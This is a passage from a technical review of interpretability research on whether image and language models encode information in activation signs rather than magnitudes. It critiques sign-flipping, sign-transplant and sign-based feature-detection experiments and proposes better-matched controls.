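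### The defence of the asymmetry

Göring and colleagues say they deliberately made the interventions asymmetric. Random magnitudes would flip signs in later layers if they propagated, so the test has to hold those signs fixed. They argue that sign flips need no such correction because flipping a sign leaves its magnitude unchanged (|−m| = |m|). They don't claim that the network could recover its signs on its own.

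This is a good reason to restore the signs when testing whether the readout depends on magnitudes, but it doesn't justify comparing the result with that of flips whose effects spread to later layers. Flipping preserves magnitudes only in the layer where it happens. The next layer receives a different vector and computes different magnitudes as well as different signs, as Göring and colleagues acknowledge when they describe the method. The flipping test therefore corrupts both signs and magnitudes, while the replacement test corrupts only magnitudes.

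A matched comparison could restore the clean state in both cases. The experimenter would flip 20% of the clean signs in each layer but pass clean activations into the next layer's calculation, so only the last layer's flips would reach the readout. The network's answer might well stay the same. Suppose 1,000 units contribute equally to the choice between two classes, with 600 in favour of the network's answer and 400 against, a lead of 200. After 20% of the signs flip, on average 560 units are in favour and 440 against. The lead is then 120, give or take 25, so the answer would almost never change.

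The opposite comparison would damage either the signs or the magnitudes at a single layer, with both matched to the same cosine, and let the damage spread through the later layers. Repeating this at each layer would show where the network is more sensitive to errors in sign than to equally large errors in magnitude.

Flipped activations can also take values that the network never produces. SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28, so flipping an activation of 3 gives a value it cannot output. Flipping an inactive ReLU unit does nothing, because its output is zero. Tanh networks collapse too, even though their flipped activations stay within the normal range, so impossible values are not the whole explanation. Still, it would be more natural to flip the sign of a unit's weighted sum before applying the activation function.

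### Training a network to keep same-class codes apart

Göring and colleagues also tested whether a network generalises because images of the same class have similar sign codes. In normally trained feedforward networks on SVHN, they measured the share of a training image's five nearest codes that came from its own class. Networks with a higher share tended to have higher test accuracy (rank correlation 0.83).

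A correlation doesn't show that similar codes cause good generalisation, so they trained networks with a penalty against them. For ReLU, SiLU and GELU, the penalty works as follows:

1. Convert each unit's weighted sum z to 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.005)), which is close to 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.
2. Join these values across all hidden layers and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
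3. For every pair of images from the same class in a training batch, square the dot product of their vectors.
4. Average the squares, multiply by a weight that rises gradually to 500, and add the result to the usual loss.

A network with eight SiLU layers of 1,024 units reached 97% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 80% for normal training. Only 34% of an image's nearest neighbours still belonged to its class. ReLU and GELU networks also got much worse on test images. Tanh networks, for which the penalty used signs instead of on-off values, were partly resistant.

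The network could still fit its training data, so the penalty did not simply stop it from learning. But the penalty may have changed much more than the similarity of sign codes. If a fraction p of the units are active for each image, and the active sets are otherwise unrelated, the average dot product is about p and the penalty is about 500p². With half the units active, the penalty is about 125, whereas guessing at random among ten classes gives a usual loss of only 2.3. The network can therefore greatly reduce its total loss just by making its units active less often.

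Sparser activity can lower the penalty while bringing sign codes closer together, because the penalty measures shared active units rather than Hamming distance. Two unrelated codes with half their units active have an average Hamming distance of 0.5. If only 5% of the units are active, the penalty falls from 125 to 1.25, but the average distance also falls, to about 0.1, because both codes are mostly −1s.

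Göring and colleagues chose this measure because, for SiLU and similar activation functions, inactive units contribute little to the next layer. Two images that each activate half the units can have orthogonal sign codes and still share a quarter of all units as active. When the researchers penalised similar signs directly in networks with these activation functions, training became unstable or the networks still partly generalised. The clearest result therefore concerns overlap between active sets, and the researchers singled out active units because those have larger magnitudes.

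The penalty also affects the full hidden states. Images with similar hidden states tend to get similar sign codes in the next layer, so the penalty can separate the codes by separating the hidden states. A network that treats images of the same class as unrelated would probably generalise badly whether it relied on signs or on magnitudes. Göring and colleagues concede that the penalty may affect correlated properties, yet conclude that class structure in the signs is necessary for generalisation. Controls that separate random pairs of images to the same extent, or that hold the number of active units fixed, would provide better support for this conclusion.

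### Phase and magnitude in images

A different intervention gives a network the activation signs from one image and the magnitudes from another. The idea comes from signal processing, where researchers ran a similar test on images and sounds decades ago.

The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns with different spacings and directions. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which gives the position of its stripes. Moving a single bright dot in a dark picture changes only the phases. Magnitude and phase together form a complex number, a point in a plane whose distance from zero is the magnitude and whose angle is the phase. A real number has an angle of 0° if it is positive and 180° if it is negative, so its phase is its sign.

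Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) found that an image rebuilt from its phases alone often looks like a noisy version of the original with its edges emphasised. An image rebuilt from magnitudes alone was a small bright patch on a dark background. Oppenheim and Lim add in their review, *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), that phase alone determines everything about a signal except its overall scale, under conditions such as finite length. They also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, and the result looked like the image that supplied the phases.

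Curtis, Lim and Oppenheim (1984) proved in *Signal Reconstruction from One Bit of Fourier Transform Phase* that most two-dimensional signals can be recovered up to scale from one bit of phase per Fourier coefficient, the sign of its real part. As in a wide layer's sign code, many signs together also carry information about magnitudes.

Image classifiers don't necessarily rely on phase the way people do. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) trained convolutional networks on different combinations of phase and magnitude and concluded that, without special training, they rely more on magnitude. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) trained ResNet-50 on images with every magnitude set to 1, or with magnitudes from another image. Both versions performed reasonably well on normal test images, so a network can learn to rely on phase if its training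 images require it.

### Transplanting signs between hidden layers

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, moved the two-image test from pixels to hidden layers. Given images A and B of different classes, the test combines A's magnitudes with B's phases or signs in one layer:

mixed state = |h_A| · sign(h_B)

The rest of the network then runs normally on the mixed state. Yıldırım counted how often the prediction matched A's class, B's class or neither, over 4,976 mixed states from 2,488 image pairs. With 100 classes, a random guess would match any given class 1% of the time.

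The test used four networks. PRISM2D and GFNet both use Fourier transforms to mix information across the image, but PRISM2D has complex-valued activations while GFNet's are real-valued. Yıldırım trained both on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The other two, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ResNet-50, are standard networks trained on all 1,000 classes.

| Network | Parameters | Normal accuracy | What B supplies | Prediction matches B, last block |
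|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM2D | 7 million | about 78% | Complex phase | 76% |
| GFNet | 7 million | about 78% | Sign | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | about 93% | Sign | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | about 93% | Sign before the ReLU | 88% |

Predictions began to follow B's signs at different depths in different networks. In ViT, they did so from the first block. In PRISM2D, about 76% of predictions matched B by layer 2, and fewer than 1% matched A. In ResNet-50, the share matching B stayed near the floor until the last few blocks. For comparison, swapping Fourier phases in the input pixels moved only about 14% of predictions to B in the two networks with Fourier transforms.

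Most of PRISM2D's operations preserve phase by design, so its result is less surprising, and the ViT result is better evidence about ordinary networks. In *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (2025), which introduced the language version of PRISM, Yıldırım and Yücedağ found that the model's learned filters worked almost as well with only their phases but failed with only their magnitudes.

This test avoids the main problem with *The Sign Code*'s comparison. It changes one layer, restores nothing afterwards, and uses signs and magnitudes from real images. But signs and magnitudes still don't compete on equal terms. Suppose the hidden states are

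h_A = (3, −1, 2, −2) and h_B = (−1, 2, 2, −3)

The mixed state is (−3, 1, 2, −2). Its cosine with h_B is 0.83, while its cosine with h_A is −0.11.

Yıldırım proves that the cosine between the mixed state and the sign donor equals the cosine between the two lists of magnitudes. Magnitudes are never negative, so this cosine is usually large, and it was 0.7 to 0.8 in the networks tested. The mixed state's cosine with the magnitude donor depends on how many signs the two images share, weighted by squared magnitude, and is near zero if their signs are balanced and unrelated. The mixed state is therefore much closer to B, the sign donor, from the start, so one would expect the readout to return B more often.

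Yıldırım responds that the mixed state is still clearly different from B, and gives more weight to the changed prediction than to the cosine. The changed prediction shows that signs affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much magnitudes matter, because flipping 10–15% of B's signs would also be expected to give a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8. A matched control would make those flips in the same layer, keep B's magnitudes, and count how often the prediction was still B's.

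Another control replaced B with a third image, C. In PRISM2D's layer 9, 84.3% of predictions matched C and 2.7% matched B. In GFNet's layer 11, 74.5% matched C and 12.0% matched B. The 12.0% is odd because B contributes nothing to a state made from A and C, and Yıldırım does not explain it.

### Average magnitudes are not dispensable

Yıldırım also replaced each activation's magnitude with its average over a batch of images, keeping the image's own phase or sign. Accuracy stayed near the normal 78% in the networks with Fourier transforms and above 90% in ViT. This is stronger evidence than the transplant experiment that these networks can classify images without image-specific magnitudes, because no second image pulls the prediction towards another class.

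Randomising the phases instead reduced accuracy to about 2%. Again, the two interventions change the activations by different amounts. Randomising the signs gives an expected cosine similarity of zero with the original activations, while replacing the magnitudes with their average gives about 0.80 on a Gaussian layer.

Setting every magnitude to 1 at all the tested sites also reduced accuracy to chance. The paper's introduction lists this among the ways of destroying phase, although it removes only magnitudes. Together with the good results from average magnitudes, this result suggests that a network may need each unit's typical magnitude even when it doesn't need that magnitude to vary between images. The 32- to 36-point losses in *The Sign Code*'s feedforward networks also suggest this, because the replacement there too gave every unit the same average magnitude.

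Yıldırım suggests that networks favour phase because a linear readout depends on a vector's direction and not its length. That explains why overall scale matters little, but not why individual magnitudes would be unimportant. Individual magnitudes also affect direction. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same signs and length but are 53° apart.

### Before or after the ReLU

ResNet-50 at first seemed an exception, because swapping signs between its blocks had almost no effect. Each block ends with a ReLU, so its outputs are never negative, and Yıldırım's method treats them all as having the same sign, which leaves nothing to swap. The weighted sums just before that ReLU include both positive and negative values. The table shows a small example.

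| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | (2, −1, 3, −2) | (2, 0, 3, 0) |
| Image B | (−1, 2, 1, −3) | (0, 2, 1, 0) |
| A's magnitudes with B's signs, swapped before | (−2, 1, 3, −2) | (0, 1, 3, 0) |
| A's magnitudes with B's signs, swapped after | not applicable | (2, 0, 3, 0) |

Replacing A's signs with B's before the ReLU turns on exactly the units that were active for B. If the swap happens after the ReLU, A's hidden state stays the same, so the prediction can't change.

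The sign information is still present after the ReLU, in the pattern of which units are on or off, although Yıldırım concludes that the ReLU hides the sign code and that only an intervention before it can recover the code. The ReLU does prevent transplanting signs while keeping magnitudes, because an inactive unit's magnitude is zero and changing its sign can't turn it on.

The same overlap explains why replacing magnitudes with batch averages after the ReLU reduced ResNet-50 to near chance. If every sign counts as positive, every image in the batch gets the same hidden state, so the readout can't distinguish them. The replacement also deletes the on-off pattern, so the result doesn't show that ResNet-50 needs precise magnitudes.

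Yıldırım's last test on ResNet-50 swapped only each channel's average over the image, which is its zero-frequency Fourier coefficient. Just before the final pooling step, this swap moved 93% of predictions to the other image, the same as the network's normal accuracy. Swapping everything except the averages had no effect. Both results follow from the architecture, because the pooling step passes on only the averages. These are never negative because they come from ReLU outputs, so ResNet-50's readout distinguishes images almost entirely by magnitude, even though signs in earlier layers help determine those magnitudes.

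## Next-token prediction and features from signs in language models

The image classifiers above chose between at most 1,000 classes, whereas a language model chooses between tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Most of the evidence on signs in language models comes from *Bag of Dims* (June 2026) and its later version, which changes several of the results. Both versions use four main models, whose names give their size in billions of weights.

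| Model | Developer | Coordinates in the hidden state | Tokens in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | Alibaba | 2,560 | 248,000 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Google | 2,560 | 262,000 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 4,096 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 5,120 | 152,000 |

### Setting every magnitude to one

Nalagatla ran the next-token test on 200 prompts, setting every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1 before the readout. With magnitudes intact, the same procedure scored 100% on three models and 99.5% on Qwen3-32B. No language model predicts real text that well, so the "correct" token must be the full model's own first choice, and the scores measure agreement with that model rather than accuracy on real text.

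Top-1 agreement means that the signs give the highest score to the token the model ranks first. Top-5 agreement means that this token is among the five with the highest scores. The last two columns use only the signs of the 800 coordinates with the largest magnitudes.

| Model | All signs, top-1 | All signs, top-5 | 800 signs, top-1 | 800 signs, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 90.0% |
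| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 73.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 51.5% | 77.0% |

With 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for results near 50% and 4 points for those near 93%. In the later version, Nalagatla and colleagues report top-1 agreement of 36.5–65% and top-5 agreement of 55.5–93.5%. Gemma's top-1 agreement fell from 49% to 42%, a difference that could arise by chance between two samples of 200 prompts.

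So the signs usually keep the model's first choice near the top of the list, but in two of the four models they change the first choice more than half the time. Agreement on the first choice also doesn't measure how much the probabilities change. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the sign-only version gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Both rank the same token first, but if that token is right, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92. Neither version of the paper reports the loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Computing either would require choosing a scale for the signs, which affects the probabilities but not the ranking.

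Setting every magnitude to 1 also removes each coordinate's typical magnitude, which seemed necessary in Yıldırım's image networks. Typical magnitudes can differ greatly in language models too, and *Embracing Anisotropy*, by Roh, Cho and Kim, describes a small set of coordinates with far larger magnitudes than the rest. Multiplying each sign by its coordinate's average magnitude might therefore raise agreement without using any magnitudes specific to the prompt.

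Even perfect agreement would cover only part of what a hidden state contains. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that trained classifiers find information in the residual stream that the next-token predictions do not contain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) measures what a trained classifier can find in a hidden state separately from what the readout expresses.

### Why 800 signs do better than all of them

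Keeping only the 800 largest coordinates improved top-1 agreement in all four models, by 4.5 to 14 points. Nalagatla concludes that small coordinates act as noise and that magnitude identifies which coordinates carry the signal.

But the small coordinates may be noisy only because the test enlarges them. If so, setting them to zero approximates their true values better than enlarging them does. The table shows the expected cosine between the original vector and its code when the coordinates are drawn independently from a Gaussian or Laplace distribution.

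| Signs kept | Cosine, Gaussian | Cosine, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Largest 800 of 2,560 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Largest 800 of 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Largest 800 of 5,120 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

If the coordinates were Gaussian, the selection would improve the reconstruction for the two smaller models but make it slightly worse for Mistral and Qwen3-32B. The improvement in Mistral and Qwen3-32B therefore suggests that their hidden states have heavier tails than a Gaussian or that their readouts depend especially on large coordinates.

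The 800-sign code also carries information about magnitudes if the 800 coordinates are chosen anew for each prompt. Specifying which of the 2,560 coordinates they are takes about 2,290 bits, so with the 800 signs the code holds about 3,090 bits, more than the 2,560 in the full sign code. The better result could come from this extra information.

### Prediction without the readout

Because this test still uses the trained unembedding matrix, Nalagatla also tried to predict tokens by sign agreement alone:

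1. Look up the embedding (the learned input vector) of every token in the prompt.
2. For each coordinate, take the sign that most of those embeddings share.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary by how many signs each token's embedding has in common with this majority pattern.

If the prompt's three tokens have sign codes (+1, +1, −1, +1), (+1, −1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1), the majority pattern is (+1, +1, −1, +1). In the three models tested, the target token was among the 4,096 best matches for 80.5–90% of prompts.

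This method compares input embeddings with one another and doesn't use any hidden state the network computes, so its success can't show that the final hidden state works without magnitudes. It also depends on learned parameters, since training produced the embeddings.

A list of 4,096 tokens is also a very loose prediction. For Mistral it covers an eighth of the vocabulary. The natural baseline is a fixed list of the 4,096 most common tokens, which ignores the prompt entirely. The paper doesn't report this baseline, but Zipf's law, a rough rule for word frequencies, gives an estimate. Under this law, the token with frequency rank r appears in proportion to 1/r, so the k most common tokens in a vocabulary of V cover

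(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V)

of the text.

| Model | Sign vote, top 4,096 | Common tokens, top 4,096 | Sign vote, top 100 | Common tokens, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 80.5% | about 68% | 53.0% | about 40% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 90.0% | about 68% | 62.5% | about 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.5% | about 81% | 58.5% | about 47% |

For Mistral, the fixed list would perform as well as the sign vote. For the other two models, the baseline is probably too low, because their vocabularies cover many languages and English prompts use only part of them. If a text draws on 50,000 tokens, the baseline rises from 68% to 78%. It would rise further if the target were again the model's first choice, since models tend to predict common tokens.

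The sign vote may even produce nearly the same list of tokens for every prompt. Some coordinates have the same sign in most tokens, and Nalagatla warns elsewhere in the paper that such coordinates can dominate comparisons by Hamming distance. For those comparisons, the method subtracts each coordinate's average before taking signs, but the description of this vote doesn't mention this step. A simple control would rank the vocabulary using the majority pattern from a different prompt. If the score hardly changed, the prompt would be contributing little to it.

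The paper instead compares the vote with a dot product that keeps the magnitudes. In Mistral, this baseline ranks the target in the top 4,096 tokens only 5.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, so beating it is weak evidence for the vote.

The first experiment does better when compared with guessing common tokens. By the same formula, always guessing the five most common tokens would score about 18% for Qwen 3.5-4B, while the signs scored 84%. The paper's own control, which shuffles the signs, is a much weaker baseline and scored 0%.

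Nalagatla and colleagues later tested sign agreement on hidden states computed by the network. They compared the signs of a late hidden state with a sign pattern for each possible answer to a factual prompt, and chose the answer whose pattern matched best. Across eight models, this gave the right answer on 67–80% of prompts, whereas the models' own answers were right on 95–100%. The signs carry information about the answer, but counting them equally recovers less of it than the model's own computation does.

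### Building a detector from example words

The larger part of the project concerns features, such as whether a token names an animal. To build a detector, Nalagatla passes every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and stores the signs of its hidden state at one layer. Each category has a list of 50 example tokens. For each coordinate, let p be the share of examples with a positive sign, and q the share of the whole vocabulary with one. The coordinate's AUC is then

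AUC = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

The detector keeps coordinates with an AUC of at least 0.75 and records which sign is more common among the examples. In this invented case, it keeps three of the four coordinates.

| Coordinate | Examples positive | Vocabulary positive | AUC | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.775 | +1 |
| 2 | 8% | 62% | 0.77 | −1 |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 0.54 | not used |
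| 4 | 82% | 28% | 0.77 | +1 |

Coordinate 3 is positive for nearly every animal, but also for most other tokens, so its sign does little to distinguish animals. A new token with signs (+1, −1, −1, −1) matches coordinates 1 and 2 but not 4, so its score is 2/3.

Nalagatla built detectors for 175 categories, including animals, emotions, parts of speech and programming terms, and ran the same search on networks with random weights.

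| Model | Best single coordinate, mean AUC | Full detector, mean AUC | Best single coordinate, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.980 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.772 | 0.975 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.993 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.978 | not reported |

Even in an untrained network, the best coordinate scores above 0.5 because it is chosen from thousands, and with 50 examples some coordinates score well by chance. Random word lists in trained models reached similar scores, with a 99th percentile of 0.64 to 0.69 depending on the model. The untrained networks therefore show no clear evidence of the categories.

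Training evidently creates the category information, but this control doesn't show that the transformer's layers create it, because the control randomises the embeddings too. In trained Gemma, the embeddings alone had a coordinate above the threshold for 153 of the 175 categories, compared with 137 at the final layer. In Mistral, the number rose from 96 of 171 in the embeddings to all 171 at layer 24. A network with trained embeddings and random layers would be a more informative control.

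Gemma's low figure at the final layer came partly from the input format. Models normally receive a marker at the start of every text, but the first version left it out. The later version adds it, and Nalagatla and colleagues report that removing it reduces the number of categories detectable in Gemma from 175 to 137.

### What an AUC of 0.98 means

The detector has to find a few dozen tokens among hundreds of thousands, so it makes many errors even with an AUC of 0.98. On average, 2% of the other tokens score above a given member of the category, which is about 5,000 tokens in Qwen 3.5-4B's vocabulary. Some of these will be members missing from the list of examples, such as plurals or words in other languages, so the true number of errors is lower. The mean AUC was still 0.977 when the other tokens came from similar categories, such as food when the category was animals.

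Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate, raised the mean AUC from 0.9814 to 0.9997. This cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.9% to 0.03%, about a sixtieth of what it was, though Nalagatla describes the AUC gain of 0.018 as almost nothing. On held-out examples, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999, which still means far fewer errors than sign counting.

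A fairer test of what magnitudes add would train the same classifier once on signs and once on full activations. In the closest experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues built two detectors of toxic prompts using the same labels. One used only sign bits, weighting each by how often it occurred in toxic and harmless prompts, and the other was a linear classifier trained on full activations. Across eight models, the sign detector reached peak AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 and the linear classifier 0.91 to 0.95. The two detectors differ in more than their inputs, but the small gap suggests that most of what a linear classifier can find about toxicity is in the signs.

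Magnitudes can also reveal features. Roh and colleagues select single coordinates by magnitude, again without training, and find that these coordinates respond to numbers, symbols or the vocabulary of a particular field.

Similar detectors also worked in image and audio models. Nalagatla tested two image models on 12 broad classes and found coordinates with an AUC above 0.70 for 9 classes in DINOv2, trained without labels, and 11 in ViT-Base, trained with labels. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer had such coordinates for all 50 classes of sound. Classifying each image by its nearest sign code identified whether it showed an animal with 93% and 96% accuracy in the two image models, compared with 60% for always guessing the larger class. Nalagatla did not run the same test with full activations for comparison.

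### Comparison with a sparse autoencoder

Nalagatla compared the sign detectors with a sparse autoencoder from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, trained on Gemma 3-4B. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features at layer 25. For each category, Nalagatla used the feature with the highest average activation on the example tokens.

| Comparison on isolated tokens | Sign detector, AUC | Best autoencoder feature, AUC | Categories where signs win |
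|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.952 | 0.824 | 173 of 175 |
| Later version | 0.990 | 0.971 | 113 of 153 |

The later comparison is more reliable because Nalagatla and colleagues held out a fifth of the examples for testing and included the usual start marker for both methods. The signs' lead fell from 0.128 to 0.019. It isn't clear which change mattered more, but omitting the marker may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage because it was trained on ordinary text.

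The later version also shows that the median category had only 11 single-token examples, although the method calls for 50. A sign detector still combines a median of 41 coordinates, while the autoencoder uses only one feature. In the first version, a trained classifier that combined 20 autoencoder features scored 0.958, slightly above the signs.

Testing on isolated tokens also favours the sign detectors, because they are derived from isolated tokens. Nalagatla and colleagues therefore added tests on whole documents, such as classifying news articles by topic. They built 16,000 sign features from the unembedding matrix, averaged each feature over a document, and trained a classifier on the k most useful ones. They did the same with the autoencoder's features.

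| Features used (k) | Autoencoder accuracy | Sign feature accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% |

The autoencoder does better than the sign features when few features are used, but the difference disappears with 50. The sign features need no training, though this test does train a classifier to combine them. Averaging the signs over a document also turns them from binary values into graded ones.

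The sign features record whether each activation is above or below that coordinate's average, so the results depend on the choice of average. On two of the data sets, the sign features trailed by 5.9 points at k = 1 when the average came from isolated tokens, but by only 1.8 points when it came from running text. The two averages give different signs for 48.5% of coordinates.

### The same token in context

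Detectors built from isolated tokens are useful only if they still work in sentences. Nalagatla found that about 58% of coordinates keep the isolated token's sign when the token appears in running text. If the two signs were unrelated and balanced, half would match by chance, so the resemblance is weak. The 42% that change give a Hamming distance of 0.42, which for random boundaries would correspond to an angle of about 76° between the two activation vectors.

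The coordinates that change sign are mostly small, and few belong to the detectors. Detection therefore gets worse in context, but by less than one might expect from the 42%. The mean AUC on 25,600 tokens of running text was 0.814 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.722 for Gemma and 0.856 for Mistral. Some of the changes may not reflect meaning. The later version reports that the average offsets of coordinates are four times as large in isolated tokens as in running text, so many signs could change simply because the offset does.

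A more specific test compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in two senses. The detector for vehicles gave "train" a score of 0.93 when it meant a vehicle and 0.45 in "train the network". The detector for metals failed on "copper", giving it a higher score in the sentence where it didn't mean the metal. Across 77 such pairs, the right sentence scored higher in 77–79% of cases for three models and in about 60% for Qwen3-32B. Guessing would give 50% for any model. Since the word is the same in both sentences, the signs must carry some information from the context.

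### Flipping a feature's signs

Good detection doesn't show that the model uses those signs. Nalagatla tested this by flipping a category's signs at a late layer while the model ran, leaving the magnitudes unchanged. The measure was the average change in the scores of the category's own tokens. There were three controls:

- Random flips changed the same number of randomly chosen coordinates.
- Disjoint flips changed another category's coordinates, except those that the two categories shared.
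- Forcing signs toward their expected values changed only coordinates that didn't already match.

The table averages the published results over five categories per model, or three for the disjoint flips.

| Model | Category's signs flipped | Random flips | Disjoint flips | Signs forced toward expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −21.8 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
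| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Flipping a category's own signs had by far the largest effect in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were animals in Mistral, which fell by only 1.9, compared with 1.2 for random flips, and countries in Qwen3-32B, which rose by 1.2. The effect appeared only when roughly 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped together.

The disjoint control is good evidence that the effect is specific to the category. The random control is weaker evidence, because it matches the number of coordinates but not their size. Coordinates in detectors tend to be large, so flipping them moves the vector further than flipping random ones.

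A token's score can fall without the token becoming less likely, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If every score fell by 20, no probability would change. The disjoint results make such a uniform fall unlikely, but the paper doesn't report probabilities. Nalagatla and colleagues acknowledge that they tested suppression only on scores, not in fluent generated text.

### Does forcing signs control for magnitude?

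Nalagatla argues that the effect comes from sign rather than magnitude, because forcing the same coordinates toward their expected signs does almost nothing. But most of these coordinates already have the expected sign, so there is little to change.

Suppose a category's coordinates hold 40% of the vector's squared length, and the ones whose signs already match hold 90% of that share. Flipping the matching coordinates, which hold 36% of the squared length, leaves a cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28 with the original vector. Forcing the others to match flips coordinates that hold only 4%, and leaves a cosine of 0.92. The paper calls forcing the signs "close to a no-op" when explaining why it fails to make the model produce the concept.

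Neither intervention changes a magnitude, so comparing them can't show that magnitudes are unimportant. In fact, the effect of a flip depends on magnitude. In Gemma, the flip comes after the last layer, so only the normalisation and the readout remain. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends on the vector's length, and flipping signs leaves that length unchanged. If each coordinate adds wᵢhᵢ to a token's score, where hᵢ is the normalised activation, flipping a set of coordinates changes the score by

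−2 · Σ wᵢhᵢ

with the sum taken over the flipped coordinates. Setting them to zero would have exactly half the effect. Flipping coordinates with contributions of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2 lowers the score by 4.6, and deleting them lowers it by 2.3. Doubling the original magnitudes of those coordinates alone would nearly double the change. A better control would keep the signs and shrink the magnitudes until the vector had moved the same distance.

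Gemma's result, the largest of the four, therefore shows how the readout uses the signs but not how later layers do. The other models still had several layers left to run, so their results provide evidence about later layers.

### Depth, and making a concept appear

In Qwen3-32B, flips had no effect at layer 48 of 64 but worked at layer 60, although the detectors were about equally good at both layers (AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90). Nalagatla suggests that the layers in between recompute the damaged signs from the context. That would also explain why a feature can be easy to detect at a layer where changing it has no effect. The paper doesn't report the signs at each later layer after a flip, which would show directly whether they recover.

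Nalagatla and colleagues had to use a different sign pattern to make a concept appear. They summed the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens related to the concept and took the sign of each coordinate of the sum. During generation, they pushed inputs to the attention output in the direction that favours this pattern. A language model judged that 60–77% of the continuations mentioned the concept and were at least as fluent as the normal output.

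The signs set only the direction of the push. The researchers set its size to a fraction of the layer's largest activations and tuned that fraction for each model. So the method steers the model by changing magnitudes as well as signs.

### Restoring signs without magnitudes

A later experiment gives better evidence that the model can use signs without the matching magnitudes. Nalagatla and colleagues corrupted the hidden state of a prompt's subject, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original signs at one layer, kept the corrupted magnitudes, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. They tested eight models, including two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

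| Depth of the restored layer | Median share of lost probability recovered, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93–100% |
| 25% | 84–99% |
| 50% | 54–97% |
| 75% | 0–47% |

Random signs made the answer slightly or much less likely than the corruption had left it. A plausible explanation for the decline with depth is that the information moves from the subject to later tokens, so repairing the subject's position no longer helps.

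Computation after the early layers may depend mainly on which token the subject is. Identifying one of 248,000 tokens takes about 18 bits, which the signs of 2,560 coordinates can easily encode. The early-layer result could therefore be explained by signs that identify the token, even if they don't preserve everything else in the hidden state.

As in Yıldırım's transplants, restoring the signs in itself makes the state similar to the original. Their cosine would be about 0.64 even if the corrupted magnitudes were unrelated Gaussian ones. The reverse test would restore the original magnitudes and keep the corrupted signs. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to make the two restored states equally close to the original.

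## Whether the coordinate axes matter

A vector's sign code depends on the coordinate axes, as in the rotated toy model. Signs and a single scale reconstruct the vector (1, 1) exactly, but rotating it by 45° gives (1.41, 0), and the relative error of the reconstruction rises to 0.5.

Rotating a vector in n dimensions can give it any error from 0 to 1 − 1/n. For a vector with thousands of coordinates, a random rotation almost always gives an error close to 0.36.

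Good sign-only results in real networks therefore have two possible explanations. Training may have given each coordinate its own content, which its sign records. Nalagatla takes this view and calls the coordinates "independent binary registers". Or the choice of axes may not matter, because taking signs along any set of axes roughly preserves the direction of a vector with many coordinates.

### How rounding alone could preserve a prediction

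If we randomly rotate a vector h, the rotated vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with its signs. If we then rotate the signs back and scale them so that their component along h equals h, the remaining error is perpendicular to h, about 0.75 times as long as h, and equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction.

A language model ranks one token above another if h has a positive dot product with d, the first token's row in the unembedding matrix minus the second's. The error from keeping only the signs of h typically changes that dot product by 0.75/√n times the lengths of h and d. With 2,560 coordinates, the factor is 0.015, so the ranking stays the same if the cosine between h and d is well above that. Among 248,000 tokens, the largest error is about five times the typical one. The top token would therefore usually stay on top if the cosine were above about 0.08 for every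 competitor, even if no single coordinate meant anything.

### The rotation test

An experiment can separate the two explanations:

1. Rotate the final hidden state at random.
2. Take the signs of the rotated vector.
3. Rotate the sign code back to the original axes.
4. Apply the model's readout, and repeat with several rotations.

If predictions from signs taken along random axes match the full model's as often as predictions from ordinary signs do, the original axes have no special role in the result. If ordinary signs do clearly better, they preserve information that rounding along random axes loses.

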